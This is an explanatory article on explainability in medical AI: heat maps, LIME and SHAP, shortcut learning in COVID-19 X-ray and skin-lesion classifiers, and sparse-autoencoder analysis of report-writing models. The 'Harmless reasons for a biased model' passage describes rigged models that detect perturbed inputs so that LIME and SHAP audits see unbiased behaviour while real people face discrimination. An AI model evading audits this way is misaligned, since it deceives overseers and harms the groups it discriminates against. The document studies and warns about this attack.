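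The team then trained the same type of network twice and compared the heat maps on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. XRAI was the most repeatable, at 0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia, and SmoothGrad was the least, at 0.176 and 0.270. Two networks trained to outline pneumothorax agreed almost perfectly (0.976). High repeatability can be misleading, though, because an edge detector would score 1. Low repeatability doesn't always mean the method is flawed either, since two equally accurate networks can rely on different parts of the image.

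### Against radiologists' outlines

Saporta and colleagues compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists on CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. They tested ten findings, including an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and support devices such as tubes. The networks had been trained on labels that recorded which findings were present but not their locations. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines on a test set of 668 X-rays, and three others outlined the findings separately to provide a human benchmark for the heat maps.

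They used two measures, intersection over union and hit rate. Intersection over union is the area shared by the heat map and the reference outline, divided by the total area they cover together. If the reference outline covers 100 squares, the heat map covers 200, and they share 60, the score is 60/240, or 0.25. The hit rate is more lenient. It is how often the brightest point of the map falls inside the reference outline. On one X-ray with fluid around the lungs, intersection over union was only 0.078, but the brightest point was a hit.

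Grad-CAM generally did best, but in the July 2022 version of the study, its overlap was on average 26.6% lower than the radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where overlap was 76.2% lower. Small findings and those with long or irregular shapes were the hardest, as one would expect from a 14-by-14 grid.

The comparison left out X-rays on which the network had missed the finding, so these differences don't come from missed diagnoses. Radiologists also disagree about where a disease ends, and their overlap with the reference was at most 0.72, for an enlarged heart. Grad-CAM's overlap was better than theirs for consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material) and atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung).

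The result for support devices suggests that overlap can have little to do with accuracy. The network detected them with an AUC of 0.969, but the overlap was 0.163 and the hit rate 0.357. Grad-CAM may have been unable to trace a thin tube, or the network may have needed only a short piece of the tube to recognise it. In the second case, a map that highlighted just that piece would be faithful but still score low.

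Heat maps tended to overlap better when the network was more confident. Saporta and colleagues suggest that the maps could therefore be safer to use when the network confidently predicts that a finding is present. The correlation across all ten findings was modest, at 0.285, and better overlap would show only that the map marked the medically correct area.

The results for three-dimensional scans in *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025) are worse. In a blinded review of 150 Grad-CAM maps from three datasets, a radiologist judged that 37 highlighted the right slice of the scan and none pointed accurately to the core of the lesion. This is limited evidence because it comes from one reader and one type of network, but Grad-CAM is already coarse on two-dimensional images and is unlikely to be more precise on three-dimensional ones.

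### Overlap and faithfulness

A heat map's overlap with a radiologist's outline measures its plausibility, while randomizing the model's weights or covering part of the image tests its faithfulness. Researchers still conflate the two. *Saliency-Bench* (2025), a collection of datasets for comparing heat-map methods, describes good maps as ones that highlight the regions with a significant influence on the prediction, "aligning the model's rationale with human reasoning." But if the model uses something that no doctor would, a map that highlights those regions will not match human reasoning.

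For example, doctors insert chest tubes to drain a pneumothorax, so a network can learn to recognise the tube instead of the trapped air. Arun and colleagues note that much of the tube may lie outside the area outlined as diseased. In the invented case below, such a network gives an X-ray a pneumothorax score of 0.95, and two methods produce different heat maps for that X-ray.

| The heat map highlights | Overlap with the radiologist's outline | Score after covering the highlighted area |
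|---|---|---|
| the trapped air | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| the chest tube | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The map of the trapped air does well on overlap but badly on faithfulness, since covering the air hardly changes the network's score. The map of the tube does the opposite. It would also be more useful to a hospital, because it shows that the network depends on tubes and will therefore miss patients who haven't been treated yet. Some COVID-19 classifiers relied on similar shortcuts.

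The average map of Arun and colleagues is plausible without being faithful. It was made without a network, so it can't be faithful to one, but it overlapped the pneumonia boxes better than seven of the eight methods did. Pneumonia shows up in the lungs, which are in much the same place on every chest X-ray. A map that is bright over the lungs will therefore look reasonable to a doctor even if the network was responding to something else.

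Poor overlap is hard to interpret too, because the network, the map or both may be wrong. Saporta and colleagues call a sound network with a bad map a "nightmare scenario," and conclude that nobody should rely on heat maps to check whether a model uses the right region.

Covering or removing regions tests more directly whether the network uses what a map highlights, but this approach also has problems. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024) reports a test on chest X-rays that keeps only the pixels a map ranks highest and measures how well the network can still classify the image. A random selection of pixels scored 0.683. Guided integrated gradients scored higher, at 0.735, but XRAI scored 0.610 and Grad-CAM 0.594, even though their maps had looked more focused and easier to interpret. The paper treats this mismatch as a reason to be cautious about the test,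 but it could equally be a reason to distrust maps that look good. The test may also favour scattered pixels because they preserve a rough picture of the whole chest, whereas keeping a few solid patches produces an image unlike anything in the network's training data.

Lago and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration recommend measuring plausibility and faithfulness separately and checking that a map is stable. When they changed the radiation dose or rotated their synthetic mammograms, the heat maps fluctuated noticeably while the detector's accuracy stayed about the same. Their removal test, in which they erased the area a map had highlighted most and generated a new map, is less convincing. In one example the new map was very different, which they present as a sign of high faithfulness, but the model's prediction had not changed. If the erased area had been the reason for the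 prediction, erasing it should have affected the prediction as well as the map.

Lago and colleagues would test explanations for stability first, then plausibility, then faithfulness, and show clinicians only those that pass all three. This would spare clinicians many misleading maps, but the map highlighting the chest tube would fail the plausibility test before anyone had checked whether the network was using the tube. Someone deciding whether to buy the software would need that map more than any of the plausible ones, so for this purpose the faithfulness test should come first.

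Clinicians tend to like heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Attribution methods, which include heat maps, were more often linked to better opinions of the AI, but their effect on decisions and automation bias was less clear.

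## Feature scores beside a hospital risk prediction

Models that predict sepsis or overnight deterioration usually work from the numbers in a patient's record, so their explanations tend to be short lists of features. A screen might show a 40% risk of sepsis and, beside it, the three features that contributed most: lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen), heart rate and age. In the additive pneumonia model, each feature's score is part of the sum that produces the prediction. For a black box, a separate procedure has to estimate the scores, and two popular ones are LIME and SHAP.

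### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It rests on the idea that a model too complex to describe as a whole may still behave simply for patients who closely resemble the one in question. "Model-agnostic" means that the procedure needs only the model's outputs. For one patient, it has five steps:

1. Make many copies of the patient's record and change the values in each copy at random.
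2. Run the black box on every copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the real record.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of the features, that reproduces the black box's outputs as closely as possible.
5. Show the weights in that sum as the feature scores.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write this as a search for the simple model *g* that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

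Σ π(*x*′) [*f*(*x*′) − *g*(*x*′)]² + Ω(*g*)

Here *f* is the black box, *x*′ is an altered copy, and π(*x*′) is its closeness to the patient. The penalty Ω(*g*) grows with the number of features in *g*, which keeps the list short.

The scores describe *g*, so they reflect the black box only as well as *g* imitates it. They also depend on which copies count as close, which a rule of thumb in LIME determines.

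### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which is based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction.

To calculate the scores, start with nothing known about the patient, so that the best guess is the average prediction. Then reveal the features one at a time and note how much each one changes the prediction. The changes depend on the order, so repeat this for every possible order. A feature's score is its average change. In symbols, the score for feature *i* is:

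φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*. The total number of features is *n*, the number in *S* is |*S*|, and *v*(*S*) is the expected prediction when only the features in *S* are known. The first bracket is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The second is the change in the expected prediction when *i* is added to *S*.

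SHAP scores always add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction. LIME doesn't guarantee this, as *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) points out. Lundberg and Lee proved that when a prediction is explained as a sum of feature scores, only one way of assigning the scores has a certain set of desirable properties. One of these is consistency: if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, that feature's score must not fall.

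The number of sets doubles with every extra feature and passes a million at 20 features, so software usually approximates the scores. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, uses LIME's fitting procedure with weights from game theory. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), the approximations assume that features vary independently. Features rarely vary independently in sick patients, and the proof doesn't cover how to calculate *v*(*S*) for dependent features.

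### Credit for a feature the model never uses

Suppose a model uses only lactate, and predicts a risk of 0.1 if lactate is normal and 0.4 if it is high. In the hospital's data, half the patients have both high lactate and a high heart rate, and the other half have neither. The average prediction is therefore 0.25. For a patient with both, the SHAP scores add up to 0.15, the difference between the prediction of 0.4 and that average.

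One version of SHAP treats the features as independent. Given only a high heart rate, it fills in lactate from patients picked at random. Half of them have normal lactate, so the expected prediction stays at 0.25. The other version accounts for the correlation by filling in lactate only from patients whose heart rate is also high. All of these patients have high lactate, so the expected prediction is 0.4.

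| What is known | Features set independently | Correlation respected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Lactate is high | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Heart rate is high | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Both are high | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| **Score for lactate** | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| **Score for heart rate** | 0 | 0.075 |

In the right-hand column, whichever feature comes first adds 0.15 and the second adds nothing, so each gets an average of 0.075. This version gives half the credit to a feature the model never uses. Clinicians would find this explanation credible because a fast heart rate is a familiar sign of sepsis.

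Both columns are correct. The independent version shows which feature the model uses, and the correlated version shows which features carry information about the model's output. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an early paper on the approach, defined the scores through conditional expectations, as the correlated version does. But only the independent version accurately shows a clinician what the model responds to. If a patient's heart is racing because of pain and lactate is normal, this model will give a low risk, but the correlated scores would lead a nurse to expect a higher one.

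The independent version also has a drawback, because it requires predictions for patients with a fast heart rate and normal lactate, and these data include no such patients. This is harmless with a model this simple, but a neural network's output for a kind of patient absent from its training data may be close to arbitrary.

### When either feature is enough

Now suppose the risk is 0.4 if either lactate or heart rate is high, and 0.1 if both are normal. SHAP can also compare a patient with a chosen reference case instead of the average, and here the reference is a patient with two normal values. A patient with both values high has a risk 0.3 above the reference. Whichever value is changed from normal to high first adds the full 0.3, and the other adds nothing. SHAP averages over both orders, so each feature gets a score of 0.15.

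Yet correcting only the lactate or only the heart rate leaves the risk at 0.4, while correcting both lowers it to 0.1. This is redundancy, where each of two or more features is enough to produce the prediction. A doctor could easily take "lactate: 0.15" to mean that the risk will drop by 0.15 once lactate is normal. An ablation test that changes one feature at a time would wrongly suggest that neither feature matters.

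The scores also depend on the reference. With the average prediction of 0.25 as the reference, each feature gets 0.075 instead of 0.15. The lactate-only model's features got the same scores under the correlated version. In this hospital the two models make identical predictions for every patient, because the two values always rise together. Their predictions would differ in a hospital where many patients have a fast heart rate and normal lactate, but the buyer could not tell this from the scores.

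LIME's scores for this patient depend on the size of the neighbourhood. One simple form of LIME switches values to normal, leaves out the penalty, and halves a copy's weight for each switch. It gives each feature a score of 0.10, so the two scores together account for only 0.20 of the 0.30. If each switch instead cuts the weight to a tenth, the scores fall to about 0.03, because the copies with the most weight still have at least one high value and so have the same risk.

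### Different lists for the same prediction

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They counted it as disagreement when two methods gave different top features, ranked them in a different order, or differed on whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down. They didn't count differences in the raw scores, which nearly all of them expected.

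Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on models that classified criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. One of their measures, rank agreement, is the share of top features that appear in the same position on two methods' lists. If one list is "lactate, breathing rate, age" and the other is "breathing rate, lactate, temperature," they share two of three features but have a rank agreement of zero.

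For a neural network that used seven features to rate defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. For news articles, where every word is a feature, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 in most comparisons. But LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Some pairs of gradient methods also agreed consistently, but they may be doing similar calculations, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

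None of these data were medical. But disagreement was worse for models with more features and tended to be worse for more complex models, and hospital risk models are often complex and have many features.

The researchers also showed 25 people, most of whom had used explanation methods in their work, pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. Users would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but the methods could still agree on the wrong features.

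Feature scores can depend heavily on a technical setting that no clinician would see, as Kamalov (2026) shows in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*. The study used a model that predicts which people with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. All 307 participants had complete records, so Kamalov could hide the results of up to four kinds of test (MRI, amyloid PET, spinal fluid and genotype) and see how this affected the Shapley scores.

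On average, the hidden tests received 12% to 23% of the credit, depending on how the model handled the gaps. When all four were hidden, they received 28% to 45%. When the software filled the gaps with average values, the hidden tests received either no credit or 17.8% of it, depending only on the reference used for comparison. They received none when the reference was an imaginary person who was average on everything, because the filled-in values were identical to that person's.

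Kamalov considers it unfaithful to credit a missing test, because the test revealed nothing about the patient. This is debatable, since the model may well have used the filled-in value, in which case the score describes the model accurately. But a doctor who sees amyloid PET among the top reasons will naturally assume that the patient had a scan. Turning the scores into prose didn't reliably correct this. When Kamalov had three language models write reports from the scores without telling them which tests were missing, the reports acknowledged only 48% of the missing tests.

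### Whether clinicians should mind

The intensive care staff whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed saw two such disagreements. These didn't trouble them much as long as the alert was right. For one patient, the prototype listed three factors from each of two explanation methods. The first method's top factor was the vital sign that triggered the hospital's alarm, but the second method's list didn't include it. For another patient, both lists included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

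One senior doctor said that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great," because it is up to the staff to find out what is wrong.

They were right about an alert meant only to bring someone to the bedside. The doctor will check the patient's breathing and blood pressure whichever list is on the screen, so a list that is wrong about the model does little harm. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, report a similar argument about the Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial algorithm that forecasts low blood pressure from the shape of the arterial pressure wave. Its output has no straightforward physiological explanation, but speed and performance may matter more.

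On a ward, unlike in the interviews, nobody yet knows whether the alert is right. If six in ten alerts are right, the doctor still has to decide whether this is one of the four that are wrong, and a reason would be most useful then. An unfaithful list can't help her judge whether the model has picked up something real, and if the list is plausible, it might persuade her that the model has.

Ten of the fourteen participants also wanted explanations they could act on, such as trends in vital signs. This is hard to reconcile with not minding which list appears. If one list starts with breathing and the other with blood pressure, the list a busy nurse sees may affect what she checks first. She would probably see only one and never learn that another method ranked the features differently. An insulin study that shuffled the feature scores, discussed later, gives some idea of how closely people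 look at them.

Even the better list in the interviews may not have been faithful, because the model might have predicted the alarm from something other than the vital sign that triggered it.

### Harmless reasons for a biased model

Hospitals and regulators may also want to use feature scores to check a model before they buy or approve it. Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest seller could defeat this check. LIME and SHAP both rely on altered records, many of which don't look like any real person's. A model that distinguishes real records from altered ones can discriminate against real people but make unbiased predictions on the altered records, and the explanation will then reflect the unbiased predictions.

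Slack and colleagues built such models from data on criminal defendants, American communities and loan applicants. On real records, the models based their decisions entirely on race or, for loans, gender. The researchers report that standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag the sensitive feature as important in any test case and flagged irrelevant features instead. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack.

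The rigged models show how a determined seller could hide discrimination, but they aren't evidence that anyone has done so with a medical product. Still, a harmless-looking list of reasons doesn't prove that a secret model is fair. Comparing the model's predictions for different groups would be a better check. It would have exposed the rigged models, because they still discriminated on real records.

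### The priest's visit

Feature scores are easier to defend as a tool for developers, who can investigate odd results. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* likewise treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model.

In *Dynamic survival prediction in intensive care units from heterogeneous time series*, Deasy, Liò and Ercole (2020) trained a neural network on 21,143 intensive care stays to predict which patients would die in hospital. They gave it every chart entry, laboratory result and fluid measurement, nearly 5,000 types of event in all, rather than selecting relevant features. With 48 hours of data, its AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.76 and 0.72 for two standard severity scores.

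Some of the events that best predicted death were resuscitation instructions, the assignment of consent to a next of kin, and a visit from the priest, none of which is a sign of disease. Families and staff presumably call a priest because they already expect the patient to die, so the model's predictions partly reflected human judgement. This improves its accuracy on past records but makes it less useful as an early warning. Abgrall and colleagues add that if the pattern of religious visits changed, the model could estimate patients' chances wrongly, and staff might act too slowly or intervene needlessly.

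Deasy and colleagues present the case as an argument for explainable models, and it is a good one. As with the asthma rule, the feature was informative because it looked wrong. But the case supports LIME and SHAP less strongly, because the ranking didn't come from either. It came from weights that the network learned and used to combine the events. Even these weights don't establish how much an event affected the prediction, since the network processes the combined events further.

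The researchers could not explain some of the rankings. For one man over 90, who had only six readings in his thirteenth hour in intensive care, the network gave priority to the code for the hospital service treating him and to a note that he had no known drug allergies.

Deasy and colleagues suggest that a clinician could ignore items like the priest's visit and consider the next most important events, but the ignored items would still affect the risk score. A developer could remove priests' visits from the data and retrain the model. This would probably leave the predictions almost unchanged, because resuscitation instructions and consent arrangements also tend to appear when staff expect a death. The developer would have to find and remove the whole group, then test the model on patients whom nobody yet expected to die.

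## Finding what image classifiers use: COVID-19 X-rays, skin lesions and internal features

Heat maps and feature scores only estimate what a network used. To know part of the mechanism, researchers have to identify an internal feature, which is a pattern of activity inside the network that represents something in the input. They then have to show what activates it and that changing it changes the output as predicted. For example, radiographers put a letter "R" or "L" on an X-ray to mark the side of the body. If a network has an internal feature for the "R" and treats the letter as a sign of pneumonia, switching that feature off should lower the pneumonia score for X-rays with an "R" and not change it for the others.

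Most evidence about clinical models is weaker than this. The table runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| What someone does | What it can establish | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Measures accuracy at the hospitals that supplied the training data | Something in the X-rays predicts the label there | Outputs |
| Measures accuracy at new hospitals | Whatever the network uses also works elsewhere | Outputs |
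| Changes part of the input, such as the "R" | The output depends on that part | Outputs |
| Finds an internal feature and what activates it | The network detects the letter, but may not use it | Internal activity |
| Changes the internal feature and checks the predicted effect | The network uses the feature | Internal activity |
| Traces how features in one layer affect those in the next | How the network gets from the letter to the score | Internal activity |

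The tracing in the bottom row is called circuit analysis. Even a complete circuit for the letter "R" would not explain the rest of the network.

### COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected the disease on chest X-rays with very high accuracy. Many of the groups had taken their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on X-rays combined in this way to find out what the networks learned.

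Their first dataset combined an online collection of 408 X-rays, many cropped from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 from a hospital run by the US National Institutes of Health. The second contained 1,596 X-rays from COVID-19 patients and 96,270 from other patients, all from the Valencia region of Spain. A network trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new X-rays from the same sources, but only 0.76 on the second dataset. A network trained on the second had an AUC of 0.995 on new X-rays from its own sources and 0.70 on the first dataset. Guessing scores 0.5, so the networks lost 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing when tested on the other dataset.

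In a doctoral thesis that includes a later version of this audit, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, DeGrave (2024) reports that nine other designs also did much worse on data from new hospitals. Other groups had published three of these designs specifically for COVID-19.

Accuracy might instead have dropped because the Valencia X-rays were harder to classify. X-rays in scientific papers tend to show obvious disease, whereas some of the Valencia patients had tested positive in the laboratory but may have had clear lungs. To check this, the researchers counted a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and accuracy still dropped.

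Their heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also side markers, arrows, image corners and the diaphragm, none of which radiologists routinely use to assess COVID-19. Several groups with similar training data had each published one to three heat maps without noting any shortcut. DeGrave's thesis recommends examining a sample large enough to represent all the X-rays.

### Images that flip the prediction

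A counterfactual image is an altered version of an image that gets a different prediction. DeGrave and colleagues made counterfactual X-rays with a CycleGAN, a system of four neural networks. One network alters negative X-rays to resemble positive ones, and another does the reverse. The other two are trained to distinguish altered images from real ones, which forces the first two to produce more convincing alterations. Training also penalizes the first two networks when an X-ray altered in one direction and then back doesn't match the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

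To turn a negative X-ray into a positive one, the CycleGAN made the lungs more opaque, as a radiologist would expect. It also frequently added or removed side markers and annotations, and it changed the brightness of the borders.

These changes show how the two groups of X-rays differ, but not necessarily what the classifiers used, because the CycleGAN had learned from the images alone. To test this, the researchers ran the altered images through the classifiers. The AUC, measured against the original labels, fell from 0.991 to 0.14 for one dataset and from 0.995 to 0.11 for the other, so the classifiers usually gave the opposite answer. The alterations must have included most of what the classifiers relied on. But the lungs, markers and borders had all changed together, so the test couldn't show how much the classifiers relied on signs of disease and how much on shortcuts.

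The researchers tested the effect of the side markers alone by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the negative X-ray, but fell only from 99.995% to 98.8% for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative X-ray's probability by more than the marker had, and none lowered the positive X-ray's probability by as much as the marker had.

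They also moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray up to the top corners, where they tend to appear in positive ones. The predicted probability rose sharply, from about 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 120, but the network would still have classified the X-ray as negative. The thesis reports similar tests on 20 randomly chosen X-rays for each edit, and the targeted edits again had more effect than random ones.

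The marker swap is good evidence that the output depended on the markers, but it doesn't show how the network processed them. The positive X-ray's score also stayed high without its original marker, so other parts of the image were enough to support the prediction. DeGrave then removed the markers from the training data by cropping every X-ray to its central 75%, but the retrained networks did no better at new hospitals. The markers were probably redundant, as with lactate and heart rate, so other shortcuts could take their place.

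Some shortcuts may go undetected even when a model is tested at a new hospital. The same type of network could learn to predict a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, with an AUC of at least 0.949 on either dataset. Men made up a larger share of the COVID-19 patients in both datasets, so a network that used sex as a clue would gain some accuracy in both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the drop in accuracy and the available shortcuts. Training a network to predict sex doesn't show that the COVID-19 classifier used sex to make its predictions.

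Better data helped more than cropping. DeGrave's thesis describes a third dataset, in which positive and negative X-rays came from the same hospitals over the same period. It had about a twentieth as many images as the second dataset, but a network trained on it had an AUC of 0.80 on the first dataset, up from 0.70. On X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on, its AUC was 0.79, far below the earlier 0.995 but much closer to its performance elsewhere.

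Researchers can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones, the shortcut is available to any model trained on them. The test found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated. Those three could still contain other shortcuts, such as side markers.

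### Skin lesions

Cutting out and swapping the colour or texture of a skin lesion isn't as easy as doing the same with a side marker. Heat maps are also less useful here, because features such as colour and pigment pattern overlap in the same part of the image. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used counterfactual images to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two were smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. DeepDerm and SIIM-ISIC were reconstructions of well-known classifiers, and ModelDerm was an academic model.

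This time the researchers trained the image generator against the classifier itself. For each photograph, the generator had to produce one version that the classifier scored as benign and another that it scored as malignant, both realistic and close to the original. The researchers also changed an earlier version of the method so that the generator would alter a feature only if that moved the score in the intended direction.

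Two dermatologists then independently compared thousands of these pairs, without knowing which image the classifier had labeled malignant. They judged which image looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words. Some images were ordinary clinical photographs, and others were taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin.

| What differed | Usual effect on the prediction | Medical relevance |
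|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermatoscope images | Recognised sign |
| More colours in the lesion | Malignant | Recognised sign |
| Irregular pigment network | Malignant, for three classifiers | Recognised sign |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Malignant, most often for SIIM-ISIC | Recognised sign |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Varied by classifier | Possible sign of sun damage |
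| Hair on the surrounding skin | Benign on dermatoscope images, sometimes malignant on others | May indicate the part of the body |
| Skin grooves around the lesion | Benign, for two classifiers | May indicate age or part of the body |
| Pink tint across the image | Varied by classifier | Probably none; reflects lighting or colour balance |
| Darker surrounding skin | Malignant | No established use; may reflect lighting, camera settings or skin tone |

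Lesion darkness was the most common difference for every classifier. ModelDerm responded unusually to darkness, possibly because its training data contained no dermatoscope images.

The researchers tested the pink tint separately by shifting the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope images. Pinker images got more benign scores from DeepDerm and more malignant ones from Scanoma, as the dermatologists had seen in the counterfactuals. The largest shift in any classifier's average output was 0.17. This is strong evidence that colour affects the classifiers' outputs, which is worrying because two cameras can photograph the same mole with different tints.

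The evidence for the other features is weaker. The researchers had no reliable tool for adding a feature such as an irregular pigment network while leaving everything else unchanged, so they had to rely on the generator and on what the dermatologists noticed. Both dermatologists could miss a subtle change that had a large effect on the score. The number of pairs in which a feature differed does not measure its importance either, because it also depends on how common the feature is and how easily the generator can draw it.

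The images couldn't show whether the surrounding skin looked darker because of skin tone or because of lighting and camera settings. If darker skin tone pushed the score towards malignant, the classifiers would be biased against people with dark skin. Even if the cause was lighting or camera settings, patients with dark skin might still be worse off, because cameras often render dark skin less accurately. The difference appeared most often with SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin.

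When the dermatologists chose the more suspicious image in each pair, they agreed most often with Scanoma. Other classifiers were more accurate, so a classifier that agreed with the experts about what looks malignant was not necessarily better at finding melanoma.

### Internal features

Both audits mainly show how a classifier's output changes when the image changes. To learn more, researchers have to work with the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. A single activation is usually hard to interpret because it helps represent several things at once.

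A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It approximates the activations as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary, only a few of which may be active at a time:

*h* ≈ Σ *z*ⱼ*d*ⱼ

Here *h* is the list of activations, *d*ⱼ is the pattern for internal feature *j*, and *z*ⱼ is how active that feature is. The autoencoder learns the dictionary by reproducing *h* as closely as possible while keeping most of the *z*ⱼ at zero.

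In an invented example, a layer has only two activations. The pattern for fluid is (1, 0), for a pacemaker (0, 1), and for an enlarged heart (0.7, 0.7). Activations of (1.4, 1.4) could mean fluid and a pacemaker, each with a strength of 1.4, or an enlarged heart with a strength of 2. A sparse autoencoder is trained to use few features, so it would represent them as an enlarged heart, which takes one feature instead of two. If the X-ray shows fluid and a pacemaker, that description is wrong.

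Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, used this method on three models that write chest X-ray reports: RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne. Such models sometimes describe findings that aren't there, miss real ones, or get their location or severity wrong. The researchers looked for internal features that affect these errors:

1. Record the activations while the model writes reports for 3,000 X-rays, and train a sparse autoencoder for each chosen layer. Each dictionary has 32,768 features, of which at most 64 can be active at once.
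2. Compare the reports that have the most errors with those that have the fewest, and keep the roughly 500 features whose activity differs most.
3. Switch off each of these features in turn, have the model rewrite the reports for 100 other X-rays, and count the errors again.
4. Suppress features whose removal reduced errors, and boost those whose removal increased them.

For the final test, they set the suppressed features to zero, doubled the boosted ones, and added the resulting difference to the model's activations:

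*h*′ = *h* + α[*D*(*z*′) − *D*(*z*)]

*D* turns a list of feature activities back into activations, *z* is the original list, *z*′ is the edited list, and α sets the strength of the edit. The edit doesn't change the model's weights.

The researchers scored the new reports with GREEN, a language model that compares them with the radiologists' originals. On 3,314 test X-rays, LLaVA-Rad's score rose from 28.5 to 31.4 and CheXOne's from 22.3 to 24.9. RadVLM's also rose by a statistically significant amount. The researchers had used GREEN to help choose the features, so some of the improvement might be specific to that score, but all three models also improved on RadGraph, a separate measure of clinical content. LLaVA-Rad's score on a third measure, CheXbert, fell slightly, from 53.3 to 52.6. The same edits also raised the GREEN score by 7.7% on X-rays from a different collection.

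This is stronger evidence than a heat map can provide, because changing the internal features changed the reports on new X-rays in the predicted direction. But in the final test the researchers edited many features at once (for CheXOne, up to 100 per list in each of four layers), so the test doesn't confirm the effect of any single feature. They also selected features by their effect on errors, which doesn't establish what the features represent. They didn't set out to trace circuits, so how editing a feature leads to a better sentence is still unknown.

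The researchers first tried replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's version, but the reports worsened sharply once the replacement made up a quarter or more of the mix. This was at least partly because the autoencoder reproduces the activations imperfectly, and the model evidently depended on some of what was missing. Adding only the difference, as in the formula, avoids this problem but leaves the missing part unexplained, so the improvement in the reports doesn't measure how much of the model the researchers explained.

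*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) studies networks that turn medical images into lists of numbers for use in other tasks. Its autoencoders reproduced up to 94.1% of the variation in those numbers, and just 10 features retained 87.8% of the performance on later tasks. These figures measure how much useful information the features carry, but a diagnostic model that receives the full list might use different parts of it.

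### Testing the names of internal features

People or language models usually name an internal feature by looking at the images that activate it most and deciding what they have in common. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) used MedGemma, a medical language model, to name features from a network trained on chest X-rays and reports. The 2026 study with the 10 features used a separate language model to judge whether each feature matched a single concept. Checking names with a second model can catch some errors, but both models may accept the same plausible but wrong name.

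Suppose a feature is labelled "enlarged heart." Many patients with enlarged hearts have pacemakers, so the images that activate the feature most might show both. Testing it on X-rays that show only one of them could give these invented results:

| The X-ray shows | Average activity of the feature |
|---|---|
| An enlarged heart and a pacemaker | 0.9 |
| Only an enlarged heart | 0.1 |
| Only a pacemaker | 0.8 |
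| Neither | 0.0 |

The feature responds mostly to pacemakers, so its label is wrong. Erasing the pacemaker from an X-ray would test this further, since the feature's activity should fall even though the heart is still large.

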